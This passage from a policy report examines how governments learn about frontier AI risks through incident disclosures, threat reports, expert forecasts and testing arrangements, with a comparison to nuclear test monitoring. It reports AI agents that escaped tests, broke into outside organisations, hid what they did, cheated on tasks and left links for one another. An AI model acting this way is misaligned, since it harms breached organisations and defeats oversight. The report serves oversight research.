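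By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer security agency. OpenAI published a fuller account in late August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes agents that broke into the company's own systems and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Other agents cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking.

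AISI's practice networks had shown that models could take over a network when testers told them to. The July breach showed that models would also attack real organisations that nobody had told them to target. But one breach cannot show how often this would happen, and the conditions were unusual. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies, which had similar incidents, largely blamed tasks so difficult that agents cheated, and small operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access. A defence ministry that used agents could make both mistakes.

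### Who decided what to publish

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The count includes only cases the company found and chose to disclose. From mid-May, its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI knew about this for weeks but acknowledged it publicly only in September, after outside researchers had documented it.

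OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A similar case may add little to an engineer's understanding of what went wrong, but repeated cases are especially useful for estimating how common the problem is. OpenAI also said that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue.

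Researchers soon traced the activity to more sites. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits in which agents left one another useful links on a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki. A list of cases can give this wiki the same weight as the German one, which had about 500 times as many edits.

Governments had little control over when they learned of such incidents. No US law required OpenAI to disclose them. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the models it considers riskiest to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the German wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell how long the report took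 to arrive.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay of at least two months was long enough for an attacker who had found the same weakness to use it many times.

### Counts without a denominator

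METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases gathered from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Even a complete list of incidents would not show which company's models misbehave most, and Anthropic's large share may only mean that it described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them.

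Comparing companies fairly requires knowing the amount of use as well as the number of incidents. If one company had 21 incidents in a million agent sessions and another had three in 50,000, the second would have fewer incidents but almost three times the rate. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. If agents keep misbehaving 100 times a month but monitors start catching 60 cases instead of 30, the published count doubles.

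Developers could give governments the number of sessions, the share they monitored and the results of drills in which staff plant known misbehaviour to see how much of it the monitors catch. With these figures and a common definition of an incident, officials could use individual incident reports to calculate a rate and track it from one model to the next.

### Misuse on other people's computers

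Developers' threat reports describe deliberate misuse by customers. OpenAI's October 2025 report covered hacking, scams and influence operations linked to states. Attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already used instead of building new methods around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Russian-language groups, for example, tried to refine programs that steal passwords or control other people's computers. Models have since become much better at hacking, so the report is a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

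Controlled tests can show that a model is able to improve such a program, but not whether criminals ask it to or whether they succeed. A developer's logs can show whether criminals make these requests on its own service, but often not whether a resulting attack succeeds, because the attack takes place on someone else's network.

The logs also don't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. If a company blocks 100 hacking groups and 40 of them switch to open-weight models, its next threat report may show less misuse even though those 40 groups are still hacking. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, a fall in reported misuse should not by itself reassure a government.

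Victims' records can fill part of this gap, because a company can investigate a break-in to its systems whichever model the attacker used. A national cyber agency could give developers technical traces from a sample of attacks and ask them to search their logs for matching activity. If the agency knew from other evidence that AI had helped in 200 of the attacks, and developers found matches for 50, their threat reports would be missing about three-quarters of those 200.

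## What expert surveys and forecasts show about disagreement

Tests, discoveries and company records describe existing models. For later models, governments depend partly on experts' expectations, which vary widely. Surveys and forecasting studies quantify those expectations. The resulting estimates are no more reliable than the experts' foresight, but they can show exactly what people disagree about, and so whether more research would reduce the disagreement.

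### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose two officials disagree about whether to spend heavily now on protecting submarines from AI-enabled sensors. One may know more about what current models can do. They may also expect different rates of progress, or disagree about whether better models would help a rival navy find submarines. Even if they agree on all three points, one may be less willing to risk weakening the deterrent.

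| Source of disagreement | Example | What technical research can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about current models | Can today's best model take over a defended network? | Settle most of it, with tests that both sides accept beforehand |
| Pace of improvement | When will a model complete a month-long research project alone? | Narrow it, with trend data and short-range forecasts |
| How capability turns into power | Would better models let a navy find submarines? | Narrow part of it, with laboratory trials and military exercises |
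| Values | How much risk is an AI lead worth? | Estimate what each choice would cost, but not say which is right |

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The researchers urge policymakers to find out whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and they identify three "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts.

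One central disagreement is over whether larger versions of today's models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the review defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The best evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models reliably handled unfamiliar tasks and long problems, skeptics of the current approach would have reason to reconsider.

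Another is how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research on AI. Developers' internal records bear on this most directly.

The third question, how quickly AI will change the economy, is harder to settle because both sides can explain the same data. One would expect fast uptake with little measurable economic effect if AI spreads slowly through real work, but also in the early years of a technology like electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. The same problem arises with militaries, since an army may buy AI tools years before it learns to fight differently with them.

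In a 2025 survey of research priorities, 53 specialists assessed 105 areas and ranked work on forecasting AI capabilities first. That fits OpenAI's interviews, in which nobody expressed confidence about predicting AI's effect on security.

### What security practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed a much larger group than OpenAI interviewed. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 of the 350 people invited, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those who answered, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

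The surveyed practitioners largely agreed about current models. For example, 87 per cent thought that AI can infer sensitive information from public sources. Whether AI can do this is one of OpenAI's twelve questions, but practitioners' agreement does not show how often it succeeds.

The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, to arrive in 2032. Four in five expected them by 2035.

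Respondents agreed less about how such systems would affect war. Asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32 per cent were unsure, 23 per cent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional wars and 15 per cent expected no significant change. They agreed more on a narrower question, with 54 per cent saying AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely and 7 per cent saying it would make it less likely. A better estimate of when AGI will arrive would therefore leave much of this group's disagreement and uncertainty about war unresolved.

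Respondents disagreed most about whether AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of the probability was 33 per cent, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The question's wording may explain some of this spread. A respondent who counts an agent escaping for a few days could cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence that this has already happened, while one who counts only a permanent loss of control would give a much lower figure.

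The group also disagreed about values. When asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name one. Two officials who both estimate the risk at 3 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to accept it, and no test of a model would resolve that disagreement.

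The survey's foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is true only of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 34 (61 per cent) put the risk that high, which is 31 per cent of the whole sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate may be slightly below their limit. The other 25 clearly put the risk above their limit.

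The institute recruited people through its own networks and their suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this may have favoured those who already consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. All the respondents were in the United States, so the survey is good evidence of what Americans who work on AI and security believe, but much weaker evidence of what officials elsewhere believe. The American views matter because some of these people advise on policy.

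### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Following the same people over time helps separate changes of mind from changes in who answers, which a single survey cannot do. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 58 superforecasters and 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers from policy institutes.

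The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On the survey's scale, electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. Mythos Preview, which brought a jump in hacking ability, was released between the two surveys, so most participants' long-range views seem to depend on more than the latest results.

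The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039.

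Those figures are conditional, so planners have to multiply them to get overall probabilities. Someone who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 25 = 20 per cent by 2039 and 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent by 2050. A one-in-five chance by 2039 matters to a navy whose twelfth new submarine may arrive around 2042, even if 2050 sounds distant.

The panel's date of 2050 is also 18 years later than the practitioners' 2032. The two groups may disagree, but they also answered different questions. A system could have human-level knowledge in every domain and still be too expensive, or too unreliable at some jobs, to meet the panel's definition.

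Asking experts about slow and rapid AI progress separately helps to distinguish their views on the pace of AI from their views on its consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent with slow progress and 5 per cent with rapid progress. An official can start from either scenario without accepting a particular date for AGI. The institute's next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits, and its forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.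 How to weigh that gain against the added risk is again a question of values.

Even complete agreement would leave a good deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the variation in forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. In statistical terms,

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

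Suppose one expert expects a capability in 2030 and another in 2040, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five years. Their individual uncertainty and their disagreement each contribute 25 to the variance (the standard deviation squared), so the combined forecast has a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of about seven years. If the two talk until they both settle on 2035 but remain as unsure as before, the standard deviation falls only to five years, and defence planners would still have to prepare for a wide range of dates.

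### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, and nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were specialists who were much more concerned.

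For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

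Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI could act autonomously, including resisting attempts to shut it down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

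Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the median forecasts were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group.

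The project had 22 participants, so it is more a case study than a measurement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants, so that group may have been unusually worried. The question was also among the hardest questions about AI to test. Experts who disagree about codebreaking in 2030 probably share more evidence, so governments should not conclude that debate among experts is useless.

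People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

### A question that would move two experts

An invented example illustrates a better crux. An AI researcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will make undersea sensing research at least five times faster by 2035. A sonar engineer puts the chance at 10 per cent. They agree to watch a randomised trial that ends in 2028 and succeeds if teams with AI build a working sensor in half the usual time.

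Each expert writes down the chance that the trial will succeed (E), and how likely the fivefold speed-up (H) would then be after success and after failure. For the numbers to be consistent, they must satisfy

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(H if not E)

| | AI researcher | Sonar engineer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fivefold speed-up, before the trial | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
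| Chance that the trial succeeds | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Chance of a fivefold speed-up, after success | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Chance of a fivefold speed-up, after failure | 12% | 3% | 9 points |

For the engineer, for instance, 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 3 = 10. Success would raise the engineer's estimate nearly fourfold, and failure would cut the researcher's by more than two-thirds. Either result would at least halve the gap between their estimates.

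The trial narrows the gap so well because the two experts disagree about how likely it is to succeed. If both had given it the same chance of success, the average gap afterwards would still be 30 points, as long as the researcher remained the more optimistic. If one result then narrowed the gap, the other would widen it. A government that wants to reduce disagreement should therefore look for tests whose results its experts predict differently, and have them write down their predictions beforehand.

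### Faster AI research and its consequences

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in a 2025 pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked participants for the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines larger training runs with better methods. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase.

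The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When participants imagined that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

Nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. If their medians were one person's forecasts, the formula above would imply that this person gave AI at most a 44 per cent chance of reaching that level, since 0.44 × 18 is about 8. It would also imply that the estimate would fall below 8 per cent if AI did not reach that level. That could leave the two groups further apart than before, even though the pilot found that AI reaching the level would bring them together.

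Both groups said they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, an easier test made up of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about consequences. For every extreme event in the survey, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects. Tests of models could therefore resolve much of the disagreement about pace but very little of the disagreement about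 how much AI would change the world.

METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### How forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. Some forecasts from the newer expert panel can also be checked, including one in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports a survey from late 2025.

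| Question | Year asked | Specialists' median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the actual result | July 2025 |
| What will the best score be on a hard programming test in 2026? | 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| How long a software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
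| What will hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | 2022 | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 |
| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | 2022 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters were even further off on AI than specialists, giving the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the specialists. These four errors are not independent, because the results on all four benchmarks reflect the same general progress in language models.

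The programming result is also less dramatic than the percentages make it look, because the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. A score of 14 per cent means about two solved and 33 per cent means five, so the forecast was off by three problems.

Mathematics provides a clearer case. The panel's experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and, according to the news site AIgazine, a 20 per cent chance by 2030. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 20 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but it fits the pattern.

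Experts have also underestimated AI progress in biology. In a study of how AI affects the risk of epidemics, most experts thought that AI would not cross one critical threshold until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but it did so in early 2025. Forecasts are not always too low, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that the project's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

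The hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts are a warning for defence planners because those technologies depended on building expensive equipment. A new submarine sensor would need both software and hardware. Experts may predict that the software will be ready later than it is and the hardware earlier than it is, so an estimate for the whole system could be wrong in either direction.

In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions with known outcomes. Individually, forecasters in neither group were more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.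 A ministry that pays for expert forecasts should therefore also ask for a trend line and have the experts explain why their forecasts differ from it. Trend lines can also be wrong, as AISI's was when Mythos Preview appeared.

Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk, so a government cannot yet use forecasters' records on 2025 to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether forecasters who do well over eight years hold different views about the long term.

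### Whether surveys mislead policymakers

Small changes in a survey question's wording can move the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median for the first question had been 2060. Officials could support very different policies depending on which of these figures they saw.

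Even careful researchers can misreport what they asked. The expert panel's first results included a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report, but AIgazine, and probably others, had already repeated the "23 per cent odds".

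Summaries also lose details. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the institute's summary of another survey made superforecasters sound more confident about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check its claim against the report.

Agreement between surveys can mislead too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters, which they take as a sign of a leap in capability that different groups can recognise. But the groups may also have read the same forecasts, and the expert panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Forecasts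 can also help bring about what they predict by attracting money and talent to the field.

The best reply to criticism of surveys is that they leave a record others can check. Critics found the error in the expert panel's report because the Forecasting Research Institute had published its questions, and readers can recalculate the practitioners' 61 per cent because the survey gives the number of people behind it. Readers cannot check OpenAI's interviews in this way. The institute has also published evidence that its own forecasters underestimated AI. Few ministers or company executives keep a comparable record of their predictions.

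This defence is strong for forecasts about next year but much weaker for forecasts about 2050, because nobody can score those until long after the decisions they influenced. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. They recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, since an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance cannot tell whether government action would alter that chance.

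They also recommend choosing observable triggers in advance. For example, a government could agree to revisit its long-term plans when AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or when it automates more than half of AI research. An official who expects AGI in 2032 and one who expects it in 2050 could both accept such a trigger if they first agree on who will measure it and what counts as half of AI research.

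## How joint programmes can narrow disagreement

A joint programme is research that developers, governments and outside scientists plan and carry out together over several years. Few such programmes exist in AI so far, and none has lasted long enough to show whether this approach narrows expert disagreement. A better-documented case comes from nuclear arms control, where scientists from rival states spent almost forty years working out how to detect underground tests.

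### Detecting underground nuclear tests

In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to find out whether governments could police a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). Underground tests were the hardest problem because a small explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that this Conference of Experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The delegates still agreed on a network of about 170 stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

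American tests that October provided more data. James Fisk, who led the American experts, told officials that these data were considerably more reliable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. One US seismologist then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, rather than the 20 to 100 estimated in Geneva, and that 100 to 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China. The true number for those two countries turned out to be about zero, so the better data had at first moved the estimate further from the truth.

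In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth describes how Soviet and American scientists argued over the new recordings in 1959. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000. Every scientist's position matched their country's.

American and Soviet scientists also disagreed about muffled explosions. American theorists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic waves up to 300 times weaker, while a Soviet scientist suggested that a cavity might strengthen them. In an American test in 1966, the waves were about 72 times weaker, compared with the 125 times predicted using a computer model, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The test settled whether muffling works,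 but experts still disagree about whether a country could secretly muffle a test large enough to matter.

The US government started a research programme called Vela and raised its funding for seismology more than 30-fold. Researchers found that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes of similar strength, which gave them a reliable way to tell the two apart. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. But the 1963 treaty had left out underground tests, and states carried out more than 1,500 of them over the three decades after it was signed.

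*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how two young Swedish researchers concluded after a meeting in 1973 that occasional expert meetings would never produce results. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) with members from both blocs. The group ran three worldwide trials of data sharing, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. More than 50 countries took part in the last one. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna), these trials became the basis of the monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That network later detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

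Data settled how many earthquakes resemble explosions and how to tell them apart, but governments still had to judge how much risk of cheating to accept. As results from Vela came in, the United States cut its demand for yearly inspections on Soviet territory from 20 to between 8 and 10, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. The United States signed the 1996 treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty has still not entered into force. An article published by the Federation of American Scientists argues that worries about verification had long been a proxy for larger disputes about national security.

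### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the nuclear bombs and the test sites, so they could settle an argument by setting off an explosion of known size. The best AI models, however, belong to private companies, so a government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to get access from a company whose sales and regulation may depend on the answer.

A test result for an AI model may also be out of date within months. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's hardest practice network, for example, but its successor succeeded in every completed run. Seismic evidence can stay useful for much longer. The National Research Council could still use the muffled explosion of 1966 as evidence in 2012, because salt and seismic waves still behaved the same way. A scientific group that waited seven years between trials of AI models, as the seismologists did between their 1984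 and 1991 trials, would miss many generations of models.

The biggest difference from monitoring nuclear tests is that AI has no single signal to detect. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that stations in many countries can record without the testing country's permission. A model that becomes good at designing sensors or planning military operations gives off nothing comparable, so testers have to measure each skill separately. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could improve their methods by recording its tests from a distance, but outsiders can learn little about an unreleased model without access to it.

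### How present arrangements differ

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up government testing of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to such a model. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers and agencies can jointly select "trusted partners", which also get early access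 so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Anthropic has a narrower arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Much dangerous nuclear knowledge is secret, so a company cannot easily judge whether its model reveals it. Anthropic therefore had the agency assess its models. The company, the agency and US national laboratories then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. It was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic now uses it on real conversations. A single accuracy figure combines missed dangers with false alarms, so a government would need the rate of each to judge how much protection the classifier provides.

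Two developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test AI models or study how they work.

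| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | What access outsiders get | Who may publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing under the June order | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The model, if the developer agrees | The government, but the benchmarks are classified | Up to 30 days per model |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI | Models, in some tests without safeguards | AISI | Continuing since 2023 |
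| Anthropic and the NNSA | Both together | Models, for nuclear risks | Anthropic has published a summary | Continuing |
| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | The laboratory's scientists | Use of a model on secret work | The government, for secret results | As long as the laboratory runs the model |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, by arrangement with Anthropic | Staff and internal records | METR, after any redactions | Eleven weeks for the October study |
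| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Each assessor, within an agreed scope | What the agreed scope allows | Each assessor, though OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | A first phase |
| *International AI Safety Report* | An international group of scientists | Mostly published research | The scientists | New editions, so far about a year apart |

These arrangements focus most on hacking. The June order's benchmarks cover only hacking, which is also the subject of AISI's most striking results. METR's work at Anthropic measures the pace of AI research. There is no comparable testing arrangement for the first of OpenAI's twelve questions, how far AI will speed up science with military uses. Los Alamos is well placed to study this question because its scientists can use a frontier model on real weapons research, but they would have to record how long the same work takes without the model.

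The length of access limits what testers can learn. On AISI's hardest practice network, GPT-6.2 Astra, a faster update of GPT-6 Astra, took a median of about 15 hours per run, so twelve runs in a row would take about eight days. Thirty days of access is therefore enough to run a hacking test that already exists. But that network took five months to build, so testers need to start building such tests long before the model arrives. The largest trial of novices in biology took eight weeks, and a similar trial that began on the first day of access would finish nearly four weeks after the model's release.

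The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest range of contributors but the least direct access. Seismology had a similar panel in the 1960s. In 1969, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, which proposed a network of 50 to 100 seismic stations. Only the later worldwide trials showed how such a network would work in practice. Governments can learn where experts disagree from a review of published research, but narrowing that disagreement requires someone to run tests that would change the experts' minds.

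### The missing programme

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there were "no coherent programs or organizational structures" for the broad coordination they thought necessary, and they considered this the most significant near-term challenge. They saw a start in workshops at Stanford, conferences held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, analysis from research groups such as RAND, and OpenAI's own conference series. These efforts consist mostly of meetings and papers, much like the occasional expert meetings that the two Swedish seismologists found inadequate in 1973.

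Several of the arrangements in the table are newer than that finding, but they don't form a coherent programme. For example, AISI and Irregular reached apparently conflicting conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because they defined a "hardened" target differently. In a joint programme, the two teams would have agreed on a definition before they began.

OpenAI held a forum in San Francisco on 17 June 2026 for people from national security, universities, philanthropy and healthcare. Pruet reports that its national security group called for "shared horizon scanning" because governments, societies and AI developers need a common picture of where the technology is going. The group feared that without it, each new capability would come as another shock to institutions.

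Pruet does not say who would do the scanning or what each side would contribute. In one workable version, developers would tell a small group of government scientists every six months what they expect their next models to be able to do and how much computing they plan to use. Military laboratories would report which obstacles are slowing their research. Under this schedule, officials would have had a regular time to hear about AI's progress in cryptography instead of depending on companies to warn them.

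A shared view can still be wrong. In 1959, American experts largely agreed that a small underground nuclear test would be hard to identify, and they were too pessimistic. Participants in a scanning exercise should therefore write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's. The spread in these estimates is useful to planners, and group discussion can easily hide it.

Pruet and colleagues also argue that the arrival date of more capable AI may no longer matter much. They say the debate has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten, and both are short compared with the time it takes to change security institutions. That is a good argument for starting to adapt now, but the debate is wider than they suggest. The surveyed security practitioners and the expert panel gave median dates for AGI that were 18 years apart, though the two groups used different definitions. The difference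 between two years and ten also matters a lot for shorter-term decisions, such as how many AI chips to buy. Horizon scanning would be most useful if each question were tied to a decision and its deadline.

### Company influence

A company that chooses its assessors and agrees the scope of their work can influence the result without altering their reports. Suppose four assessors each estimate how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task. The true rate is 50 per cent, and their estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points. If the company publicises only the lowest estimate, that figure will average about 40 per cent, even though every assessor was honest.

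OpenAI's four assessors can publish independently, which is a good safeguard against this kind of selection, but only if their scopes overlap. If one assessor studies hacking and another studies deception, nobody can compare their findings. OpenAI can also ask for publication delays, and the agreements should set a maximum, because a long enough delay would hold back a warning about a current model until that model is outdated.

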